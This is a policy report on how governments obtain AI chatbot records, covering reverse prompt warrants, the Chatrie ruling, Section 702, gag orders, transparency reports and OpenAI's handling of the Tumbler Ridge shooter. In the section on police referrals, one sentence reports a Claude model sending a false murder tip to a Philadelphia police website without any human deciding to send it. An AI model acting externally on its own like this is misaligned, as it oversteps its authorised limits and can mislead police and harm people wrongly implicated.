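Federal investigators have so far acted as if they need a warrant to obtain chat records. In January 2026 the FBI obtained one for a stalking suspect's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, the FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman resembling the victim's wife. The FBI already knew whose account it wanted, so this was an ordinary demand like those email companies receive every day. The warrant remains sealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on the Stored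 Communications Act (SCA).

The labs' policies vary in how firmly they require the government to get a warrant for the content of chats. OpenAI's is explicit about requiring one. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy calls for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which would let xAI accept less than a warrant. EFF also thinks Anthropic could be more precise. A lab that has publicly committed to requiring a warrant can point to that commitment when an investigator arrives with a subpoena, and users can notice if the lab later weakens the wording.

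### The first known reverse prompt warrant

A *reverse prompt warrant* orders a lab to identify the users who entered a given prompt, rather than to hand over a known user's records. The first known example came from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency that had been trying since 2019 to identify the person behind a group of child-abuse sites on the dark web. heise online's *Precedent* reports that there were at least 15 sites, with at least 300,000 users in total.

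While chatting with an undercover agent, the suspected administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some of the results. The prompts had nothing to do with the crimes. In one, the suspect asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Another exchange, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump. HSI still had only an online username, but it now also had the exact wording of some of the suspect's prompts and ChatGPT's replies.

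Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) obtained the warrant in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, entered "on about April 18, 2025", and by ChatGPT's replies. It demanded the user's name, account credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying details for that month. Brewster (2025) first reported the warrant in Forbes, in *First known ChatGPT data warrant sparks civil society calls*, after a court in Maine unsealed the papers in October. The warrant also covered payment data and the user's other conversations with ChatGPT.

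OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect, but nobody outside the case knows what the spreadsheet contained, so it is unclear whether it contributed to the arrest.

The warrant was unusually narrow. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn judged that it was properly limited to one person and that the affidavit gave ample evidence tying that person to the sites. The long replies made a false match very unlikely, because a model rarely produces the same long text twice. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had searched for a street address might cover an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

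OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but this one named no account. OpenAI seems to have found the account from the text of the conversation. If so, it can presumably also list every account that entered a similar prompt, and may already have something close to a searchable log of everyone's conversations. Pfefferkorn noted that much remains unknown, including how far back such a search can reach, how much work it takes and whether paid accounts differ from free ones.

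OpenAI could reject a broader demand under its existing policy, since a prompt that fits a thousand users does not identify any of them unambiguously. But a company's policy does not bind a court. If a judge signed a warrant for all thousand, OpenAI would have to comply unless it persuaded a court to quash or narrow the warrant. Google secretly challenged a similar warrant from 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). The warrant was for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the same investigation, but called this one "grossly overbroad" because it would expose innocent people over politically oriented searches.

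### Chatrie v. United States

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a reverse search for the first time. The case concerned a *geofence warrant*, which police use to learn from a company whose phones were in a given area at a given time. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. When the police ran out of leads, they obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes.

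The search had three stages. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. The police then picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a federal grand jury charged with the robbery.

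In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

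The government had relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine dates from cases in the 1970s about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. In 2018 the Court declined to apply it to a week of location records from a mobile network. Kagan declined again, even though Chatrie had switched on Location History himself and the police took only two hours of data. She reasoned that people do not truly share information with a company just by using the ordinary features of their phones.

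The justices did not decide whether this warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. That court must consider whether each stage had probable cause and whether the warrant described specifically enough what the police could take at each one. It may also allow the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that outcome, and notes that nobody yet knows whether a geofence warrant can be valid. Another federal appeals court held in 2024 that such warrants are general searches, which the Constitution forbids.

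*Chatrie* helps users considerably when police make an ordinary demand for one suspect's chats. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as private even when Google stores them. She also refused to decide protection app by app, based on how optional each feature is. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks this suggests the warrant requirement may extend to other cloud data. A federal appeals court had already required warrants for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and a commentary in Best Lawyers argues that the two rulings together protect prompts.

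A prosecutor could reasonably reply that the holding covers only location data. Kagan also stressed that Google's users did not want a third party to see or use their movements, whereas someone who sends a prompt does want the company's model to use it. In January 2026, federal judge Sidney Stein relied on a similar point in a copyright case against OpenAI. According to Common Dreams, he found that users had a weaker privacy interest in their chats than in wiretapped calls because they had voluntarily disclosed the chats to a platform that kept them.

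That ruling came before *Chatrie* and concerned chats with the names removed, so it is a poor guide to what a criminal court would do now. The objection would also seem to apply to the documents and calendar entries that people give Google so that its software can work on them, yet Kagan listed both among the private materials. Gorsuch might supply a sixth vote on different grounds, because he treats stored location history as the person's own papers, and a long conversation with a chatbot looks more like a diary than a list of coordinates does. Users have a weaker case when they connect plug-ins and agents from several companies, because, as the Perkins Coie panel warned, a court might find less privacy in data that so many firms can see.

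The ruling settles much less about reverse prompt warrants. If it extends to chats, the police will need a judge's approval to search everyone's prompts, but they generally seek a warrant for this already. The Court left open the harder question of whether a judge may approve such a search at all. State courts disagree even on whether the police need a warrant to ask who searched for a particular term. Colorado's highest court required one in 2023, but Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that the police did not need one. A lab that receives a broad demand this year will therefore have good arguments against it but no binding precedent.

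### Deciding what to keep

A new type of government demand can quickly become common once a company has met the first one, as happened with Google and geofence warrants. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, they made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

Google first tried to manage the demands through procedure, working out the three-stage process with law enforcement so that the police would see names only at the end. The process gave some protection in Chatrie's case. Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that officers had initially asked for the expanded data and account details of all 19 people. Nothing in the warrant prevented this, and they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. But this left Google's staff doing work that the Constitution assigns to a judge, and some of the data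 still showed innocent people travelling to homes, a school and a hospital.

In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. Users kept the feature, but Google told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. The police lost a method that had sometimes identified a criminal when they had no other leads, though the Court noted some uncertainty about how often it worked. They can still ask other companies whose apps record location, or seize a person's phone once they have a suspect.

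A company that objects to demands for data has to win each time, often in secret and against a government that may also be a customer. If it doesn't have the data, it has nothing to hand over, even under a valid warrant. Pfefferkorn quotes an essay in which Jackie O'Neil, then a Harvard law student, argues that police remain dependent on large companies unless the law can make those companies retain or organise their data. A lab's decisions about how long to keep chats and whether to index them may therefore affect its independence more than its lawyers do.

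Courts can also make a lab keep chat records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to do so. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* explains that the order covered temporary chats and the output of paying business customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The private lawsuit thus preserved data that police could have requested with a warrant. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and by early 2026 the demand had grown past 100 million.

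Deleting chats also has commercial drawbacks. Users like a chatbot that remembers them, and a lab uses stored conversations to improve its models and investigate misuse. Christakis argues that the choices that make a chatbot useful also expose its records to the police, litigants and hackers. OpenAI still receives only hundreds of demands every six months, so a lab probably gives more weight to the commercial reasons for keeping data than to the risk of a warrant.

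Meta has tried to avoid part of this trade-off with a WhatsApp mode, launched on 13 May 2026, that lets people talk to its AI without Meta being able to read the conversation. The phone first checks which software is running in a sealed area of a processor in the data centre, then encrypts the prompt so that only that area can decrypt it. The model processes the text there and sends back an encrypted reply. Apple has used a similar system for some of its phones' AI features since 2024. If the hardware and software work as intended, a company using such a system would have no chats to hand over in response to a warrant.

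The objection to such a mode is that the company cannot see conversations, so it cannot have a person review them, connect suspicious behaviour across accounts or call the police when someone plans a murder or a suicide. This loss is real but limited, because the model still processes every prompt and can refuse to help or urge the user to call a crisis line. The missing checks matter more for a lab whose models can assist with a serious cyberattack than for a company whose assistant mostly answers questions inside a messaging app.

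Private processing also limits the lab's own freedom, because it can no longer choose to help the police in a case it thinks deserving. Rozenshtein's old worry about engineering that defeats lawful powers applies in full. But the lab also no longer depends on its leaders having the courage to refuse an improper demand. A government could respond by ordering the company to change the software, as the FBI tried to make Apple do in 2016. Such a change would be harder to make in secret if users' phones and outside researchers could check what the servers are running.

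### Section 702 and foreign users

A lab's foreign users have much weaker protection than its American ones, because a Section 702 directive needs no separate court order for each target. In April 2024 Congress expanded the list of companies that can receive these directives to include any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change followed a FISA court ruling that one company fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to use the new clause only for companies of that type.

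Section 702 probably covered AI labs even before the 2024 change. Its older definition already includes electronic communication services and remote computing services, and it takes both terms from the statutes that govern warrants for stored data. The argument that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects Americans' chats therefore also implies that the lab can receive a Section 702 directive. To stay outside the older categories, a lab would have to argue that the SCA does not cover it. That would weaken its American users' protection, and the 2024 clause would probably still cover the lab because its servers store communications. No public ruling confirms this reading, and the public would not ordinarily learn that a lab had received a directive.

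Under Section 702, chat records may expose Americans less than email does. The surveillance usually collects Americans' messages because they wrote to a foreign target, and a conversation with a chatbot has only one human participant. But if a target in Berlin lets an AI agent read and answer email, the lab's logs may include messages from colleagues in Boston.

Congress could have reconsidered the definition when the law came up for renewal in 2026, but it did not agree on an extension in time. On 5 June a procedural vote in the Senate failed after seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Those Republicans wanted changes to the surveillance power, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). The appointment of Bill Pulte as acting director of national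 intelligence caused a further dispute. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension and left for a recess, and Section 702 lapsed the next day with the wider definition still in its text.

The lapse did not release any lab from a directive already in force. It also left open how far a directive can require a lab to change a product's design. Section 702 requires a provider to supply all the "information, facilities, or assistance" that the collection needs, which is broader than a warrant for stored records. The government might argue that this includes altering a private mode so that the company can read a target's chats. A lab could challenge the demand in the FISA court, but users would probably not hear the arguments or learn the outcome.

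## Gag orders and transparency reports

A company that receives a secret demand for a user's data usually cannot tell the user, and sometimes cannot tell anyone. In an ordinary American criminal case, a judge can add a gag order to a subpoena or warrant. FISA orders generally require secrecy from the start. With an NSL, the FBI issues both the demand and the gag. A senior official must first certify that disclosure may endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). What a lab may publish about these demands depends on rules that internet companies fought over for twenty years.

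### How companies won a limited right to speak

In 2004 Nicholas Merrill ran Calyx, a small internet access and consulting business in New York. According to Jaffer (2015), in *A Decade-Old Gag Order, Lifted*, an FBI agent handed him an NSL at his office demanding information about a subscriber. The letter forbade Merrill to tell anyone about it, with no exception for lawyers. He consulted a lawyer anyway and sued that April as John Doe. He was the first person to challenge an NSL in court, according to the ACLU's *National Security Letter Recipient Can Speak Out For First Time*.

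The Intercept (2015) reported that Merrill never handed over the records, and that the FBI eventually withdrew its demand but kept the gag in place. He could not reveal his own name until 2010, and Judge Victor Marrero lifted the rest of the gag in 2015. According to emptywheel's *John Doe Ungagged*, Marrero reasoned that a private citizen should be free to repeat what a government agency has already made public, at least once the investigation is over and nobody's identity still needs protecting.

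The letter turned out to ask for much more than a name and address. According to Merrill, the FBI thought it could use an NSL to get a customer's web browsing history, online purchases and the internet addresses of everyone the customer had corresponded with. The FBI cannot use an NSL to get the content of messages, so it should not be able to get prompts. But a log of the services an AI agent contacted resembles a browsing history. A lab that received a demand for such a log could cite a 2008 opinion by Justice Department lawyers, which limited NSLs to basic subscriber and billing records.

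Yahoo fought a larger demand in court and lost, but could not disclose this for years. In late 2007 the government ordered it to help collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, under a temporary law that Section 702 later replaced. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment. The FISA court ruled against it in April 2008, and the government asked for fines starting at $250,000 a day. Yahoo began to comply, and its appeal failed that August.

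The appeal court published its opinion in January 2009 with Yahoo's name blacked out. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that listed Yahoo as a source of NSA data, and many people took it for a willing partner. The government did not release most of the case file until September 2014. The secrecy also affected the public debate over Section 702, which Congress passed in July 2008 while the appeal was pending, because the public did not know that a large company considered the existing orders unconstitutional. Rozenshtein argues that companies can draw in the rest of the government, but this works poorly when they have to resist in secret.

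Google started publishing counts of government demands in April 2010, and other companies followed, but these counts covered ordinary criminal process. In March 2013 the FBI let Google report the number of national security letters it received in ranges of a thousand. Otherwise, the government treated even a company's total number of national security demands as classified. Yahoo could include national security requests in its first report, that September, only by combining them with all other requests in a single figure, according to The Verge's *Yahoo publishes first transparency report, but can’t provide NSA specifics*.

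After Snowden's leaks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn asked the FISA court for permission to publish more about the national security requests they received. They dropped their cases in January 2014, when the government agreed to let them report the number of requests in bands. Congress wrote the bands into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and added narrower ones. The Act also made it easier to end the gag on an individual national security letter (NSL), by letting a company make the government justify the gag before a judge and by requiring the FBI to review whether each gag is still needed. Yahoo published three NSLs in June 2016, and Google published eight that December.

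### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

Twitter thought the bands gave its users too little information. On 1 April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013, with the exact number of NSLs and FISA orders it had received, including any zeros. The draft also gave the figures in narrower ranges that began at one, so readers could tell a few demands from none. The FBI replied that the numbers were classified, but it was willing to let Twitter say that the demands affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued in October.

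The government investigated one of Twitter's outside lawyers for a security clearance and found no problem, but refused to show him the secret evidence because he had no "need to know" it. The Ninth Circuit judges read the evidence without him and ruled for the government in March 2023. They found that the restriction on Twitter's speech passed strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test for such restrictions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, which uses the company's new name.

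The government relied on a declaration by Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official. Tabb argued that exact figures would show adversaries where the FBI was looking and which services they could safely use. He also argued that if Twitter published its numbers, other companies would do the same, and a foreign intelligence service could combine them. The concern is reasonable when the numbers are small, since a spy who learned that a service had received no demands might well move there.

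The EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The figures were more than nine years old when the court ruled, which supports that criticism. The trial judge had accepted that disclosing them could still cause grave harm, based on evidence that Twitter never saw and so could not answer. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the federal courts, so either lab would face this precedent if it tried to publish exact numbers.

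### The four ways to report

The 2015 law offers companies four reporting formats, and FindLaw reproduces the text. In each, the company gives the number of demands and the number of "customer selectors", such as accounts, that the demands targeted.

| Width of band | How often | What the company can show separately | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every six months | NSLs, FISA demands for content and FISA demands for other data, with some further detail on the last | FISA figures at least 180 days old |
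| 500 | Every six months | NSLs, FISA demands for content and FISA demands for other data | FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| 250 (used by OpenAI) | Every six months | Nothing, only a combined total | None |
| 100 (used by Anthropic) | Once a year | Nothing, only a combined total | At least one year |

Anthropic's format gives a tighter limit but older information, because the company cannot publish its range for 2025 before the last day of 2026. With the two widest bands, a company must also wait 540 days before it counts the first FISA order for a new product. An AI lab might have replaced the product by then.

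The law also lets the government and a company agree on some other form of publication. A lab could therefore ask to publish more, and a lab that the government badly needs might have some leverage, but officials would still have to consent.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies try to get around gag orders with a *warrant canary*, a regularly repeated statement that they have received no secret demands, which they withdraw once it is no longer true. Apple stated in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The statement was missing from a 2014 report. Reddit dropped a similar statement in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.

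When a canary disappears, readers have to guess why. The company may have received a demand, its lawyers may have become more cautious, or someone may have rewritten the page. The EFF and other groups ran a website that tracked canaries, but gave it up in 2016 after late updates and small changes of wording had caused false alarms. A canary also works only once. A large company will probably receive some national security demand sooner or later, and after that readers cannot tell from the missing sentence whether it has received one or a thousand. American courts have not settled whether withdrawing a canary breaches a gag order, or whether the government could force a company to keep publishing a false one.

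A company that has received no demands can still say so, because the reporting law covers only companies under a duty of secrecy. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, lists "None" for every half-year from January 2020 to June 2025. A lab that publishes a band may also have received no demands, since a cautious company might use the band from the beginning so that a later switch from "None" would not reveal its first demand.

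Canaries may work better for demands that a company never expects to accept. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, publishes a list of things it has never done, such as handing over its encryption keys or installing law enforcement equipment on its network. A lab could likewise state publicly that it has never altered a model's answers to a particular user at a government's request. The statement would be useful even if the lab never withdrew it, because staff could point to it when an official asked for such a change. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on government requests contain no such statement.

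### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

A company can publish exact totals for data demands in ordinary criminal cases. The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in four six-month periods and how many led it to disclose data.

| Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 received, 6 answered with data (75%) | 29 received, 18 answered with data (62%) | None |
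| July–December 2024 | 13 received, 10 answered with data (77%) | 57 received, 43 answered with data (75%) | 1 received, 1 answered with data |
| July–December 2025 | 75 received, 62 answered with data (83%) | 224 received, 146 answered with data (65%) | 10 received, 1 answered with data |
| January–June 2026 | 146 received | 620 received | 28 received |

Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, content requests grew about 18-fold and non-content requests about 21-fold. Requests seem to have grown faster than ChatGPT's audience, which rose from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. In the latest half-year, content requests almost doubled and non-content requests almost tripled. Investigators may be learning to treat a chatbot account as an ordinary source of names and login records, as they already treat an email account.

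The disclosure rates show no clear trend. The rate for content rose from 75% to 83%, but the 2024 rate was based on 21 requests in total, so a few different decisions would have changed it considerably. The rate for other data rose and then fell. OpenAI does not say how many of the unsuccessful requests it rejected. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives only the number of requests received.

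The account figures are more reassuring. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data on 307 accounts in response to 146 requests, and content from 84 accounts in response to 62. These averaged roughly two accounts and one account per request, and the totals are too small for any successful request in those categories to have covered thousands of users. A year earlier, OpenAI had disclosed non-content data on 114 accounts in response to 43 requests, so the average request for such data had not become broader.

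However, a reverse prompt warrant would be hard to spot in these figures. It would count as one request, and the accounts column would include only the users whose data OpenAI handed over, even if the company had searched everyone's conversations to find them.

Anthropic has received far fewer requests than OpenAI. In the second half of 2024, it received one non-content request and provided no data. It received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts. OpenAI received almost 14 times as many content and non-content requests in the same six months.

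Anthropic has fewer consumer users, which probably explains much of the difference. It also asks agencies to go directly to its customers where possible. If the police want an employee's chats with Claude and the employer has its own copy, they may serve the demand on the employer, and Anthropic's count will not include it. A low count can mean that investigators are not interested in a lab's data or that they are getting it from somebody else.

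Anthropic also publishes the number of times agencies asked it to preserve data while they sought a court order. It received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI accepts these requests too but does not count them in its reports.

Other large AI companies are harder to compare. Governments made 374,516 requests for user data to Meta in the first half of 2025, and Meta supplied data in 78.7% of cases, according to Voronoi, a data visualisation site. That total does not separate out requests for conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Google has likewise reported demands by country and type of legal process rather than by product, so requests for Gemini chats would be counted together with requests for Gmail. xAI does not appear to publish regular counts for Grok, although the FBI's warrant in the stalking case shows that the company receives demands.

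This matters more as the established internet companies gain users for their chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides chatbots, so their reports show how quickly police interest in chat records is growing. If people move to an assistant built into their phone or messaging app, the same demands won't be distinguishable in that company's reports, even if it reports as diligently as before.

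### How much a reporting band can hide

For the first half of 2024, OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 national security demands, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. It reported the same ranges for the second half of 2025. The number of demands could have risen from 0 to 249 between those periods, or fallen from 249 to 0, without changing the published range. OpenAI would report the next band only if it received at least 250 demands in a half-year.

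In the first half of 2024, OpenAI received 37 ordinary requests, so its secret demands could have numbered anywhere from zero to almost seven times as many. In the second half of 2025, it received 309 ordinary requests, and secret demands could have added at most about four-fifths to that total. OpenAI's reporting band has therefore become somewhat more informative as ordinary requests have grown. Anthropic's band is narrower. It reported between 0 and 99 demands for all of 2024, whereas OpenAI could receive 498 in a year and stay in its lowest band.

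The upper limit still gives a sense of scale. Google has reported that FISA demands for content covered tens of thousands of its accounts in a single half-year. If OpenAI's national security demands affected fewer than 250 accounts in the second half of 2025, the intelligence agencies were not yet compelling it to supply chats on that scale. The limit covers only legal demands on OpenAI itself, so it excludes chats that an agency obtained by hacking a target's phone or by demanding them from another company that hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers.

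The government publishes more precise figures about its own requests. The law, as printed on GovInfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose each April how many NSLs the government issued in the previous year and how many requests for information they contained. These totals cover all companies, so they cannot show whether agencies are turning to AI labs. A combined annual figure for the major labs could show this, and it would be much harder to object to than Twitter's draft because a spy could not use it to work out which chatbot was safe to use.

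### Dealings that the reports do not count

Labs also give the police information without being asked. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 such referrals between July and September. OpenAI disclosed the number in a separate safety post, without saying which countries or agencies received the referrals. At that pace it would make over 400 in six months, compared with the 794 government requests it received in the first half of the year. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from early 2027 but has not committed to including detailed referral counts. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of child-safety reports it makes, but its transparency page has no figure for other referrals to the police.

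The reports also exclude government use of models under contract. An agency that uses a lab's model to sort seized messages or intercepted calls does so as a customer, without requesting user data. A lab could report few demands while its model helped an agency read the communications of thousands of people who had never used a chatbot.

Governments sometimes ask a lab to withhold content or access. OpenAI's policy requires officials who want content restricted to submit a written request explaining its legal basis. The company then considers, among other things, the effect on users' human rights. Its reports on user data do not include these requests. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring companies to report orders from authorities in member states. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* is its annual report under that Act. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy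 Brief on Government Interventions in AI* goes further, recommending that companies notify affected users, where the law allows, whenever a government restricts their access to an AI service.

A government can also ask a lab to hold back a whole model. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*. OpenAI announced this itself in a blog post. The request affected far more people than any warrant, but the tables in the company's transparency reports have no category for such requests.

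Transparency reports also omit government purchases of data. An agency that buys users' chats from a data broker serves no legal process on the lab, and the lab may not know that the broker has them. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with about eight million users had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and passing them to a data broker. Koi did not report that a government had bought the conversations, but a transparency report by OpenAI or Anthropic could not have included such a purchase.

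OpenAI's reports on government demands also exclude demands from private litigants, which the company handles under a separate procedure (OpenAI, 2026). The court order to give the New York Times's side 20 million conversations therefore added nothing to the reported figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users of demands unless the law forbids it, and OpenAI says it will notify them later if a gag order expires. But neither company publishes how many demands in ordinary criminal cases came with gag orders, or how many of the affected users it eventually notified. In its 2016 lawsuit over gag orders, Microsoft disclosed that it had received nearly 2,600 of them in 18 months, about two-thirds with no end date. Those figures helped Microsoft make an argument about government practice rather than just individual cases.

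## From monitoring users to reporting them to the police

A *referral* starts with a lab's own suspicion of a user, whereas a warrant reaches the lab because an investigator already suspects someone. The lab's software flags a conversation, an employee reads it, and the company decides, without a judge, whether to tell the police about a person they may never have heard of. Outside child-abuse cases, American and Canadian laws largely leave this decision to the company.

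### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI outlined its process for reviewing users' conversations in a blog post in August 2025. Its vice-president of global policy gave more detail the following February in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated classifier scans conversations and flags those that show signs of prohibited use. Employees read the flagged conversations and can ban the account if they decide the user has broken the usage policy. They also consider whether to refer the user to the police.

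OpenAI said in the 2025 post that it did not refer people to the police if they threatened only to harm themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A month later the company announced an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

| Step | Who sets the threshold | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | OpenAI | That the system looks for signs of violence, and that the company will reassess its thresholds periodically |
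| Human review | OpenAI, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | What reviewers decide, but little about how many flags they read |
| Ban | OpenAI | The usage policy |
| Referral | OpenAI, within the limits of US privacy law | The general standard, and a count of more than 200 referrals for July to September 2026 |

The limits in the last row come from the SCA. If the Act covers chats, a lab can voluntarily give them to the police only under one of its exceptions. The obvious one is for emergencies, which also governs urgent requests from police. To refer less urgent cases, a lab would need another basis, such as the user's consent through the terms of service, and a court might doubt that a clause few people read amounts to consent.

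The process also assumes that a person makes the final decision. In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website without anyone at Anthropic having decided to send it. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's classifier flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some reportedly urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, Mother Jones (2026) reported. OpenAI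 banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before taking her own life. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. Once the police had released Van Rootselaar's name, the company found a second account she had opened after the ban and gave them that one as well.

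Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February, and ministers said afterwards that they were disappointed. In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, she said, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and, at the ministers' request, to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.

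O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the killings. OpenAI did not say exactly when the criteria took effect, although Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that its journalists asked. If the criteria were already in force in February, OpenAI apparently had not applied them to accounts it had banned earlier. A lab that lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police could reopen its most serious old cases with little extra work, since its staff have already read them.

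OpenAI has admitted that it flagged the shooter's account, had people review it, banned it and decided not to call the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

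British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province alleges, but has not yet proved, that the company's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, and that the leadership overruled it. It also claims that a single phone call could have prevented the attack. That is harder to establish than the recommendation, because it depends on what the police would have found and whether they would have had grounds to act.

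Victims' families had already sued, and in one lawsuit they allege that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The word "planning" seems to contradict O'Leary's statement that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning. But the phrase may be the name of a category that covers violent talk as well as plans, in which case it reveals little about what the reviewers read.

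The plaintiffs in the same lawsuit argue that OpenAI already knew people had used ChatGPT to plan violence. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it identified an account associated with the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and says it gave information to the police soon after the attack. The company faces a criminal investigation in Florida and denies wrongdoing.

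No court has ruled on whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar. In September the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia, where the evidence and the institutions involved are. A dismissal on those grounds would not settle whether OpenAI should have made a report.

Banning a dangerous user without referring them to the police can also make them harder to follow, because the company loses sight of the account its staff know about and the user can open another without their knowledge. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist, reviewed large parts of Van Rootselaar's chat history and reported in September that the violent conversations had continued up to the day of the attack. OpenAI did not answer when Follman asked whether its systems had ever flagged Van Rootselaar's second account, according to *Ottawa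 says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

British Columbia has also asked OpenAI for the chat history, and the company has refused. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said everyone should be asking why. OpenAI may have a principled reason, since its policy is to release content only under a warrant or its equivalent, and the province is now its opponent in court. But after Tumbler Ridge, a lab that insists on procedure may appear to be protecting itself rather than its users.

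### Canadian law on reporting

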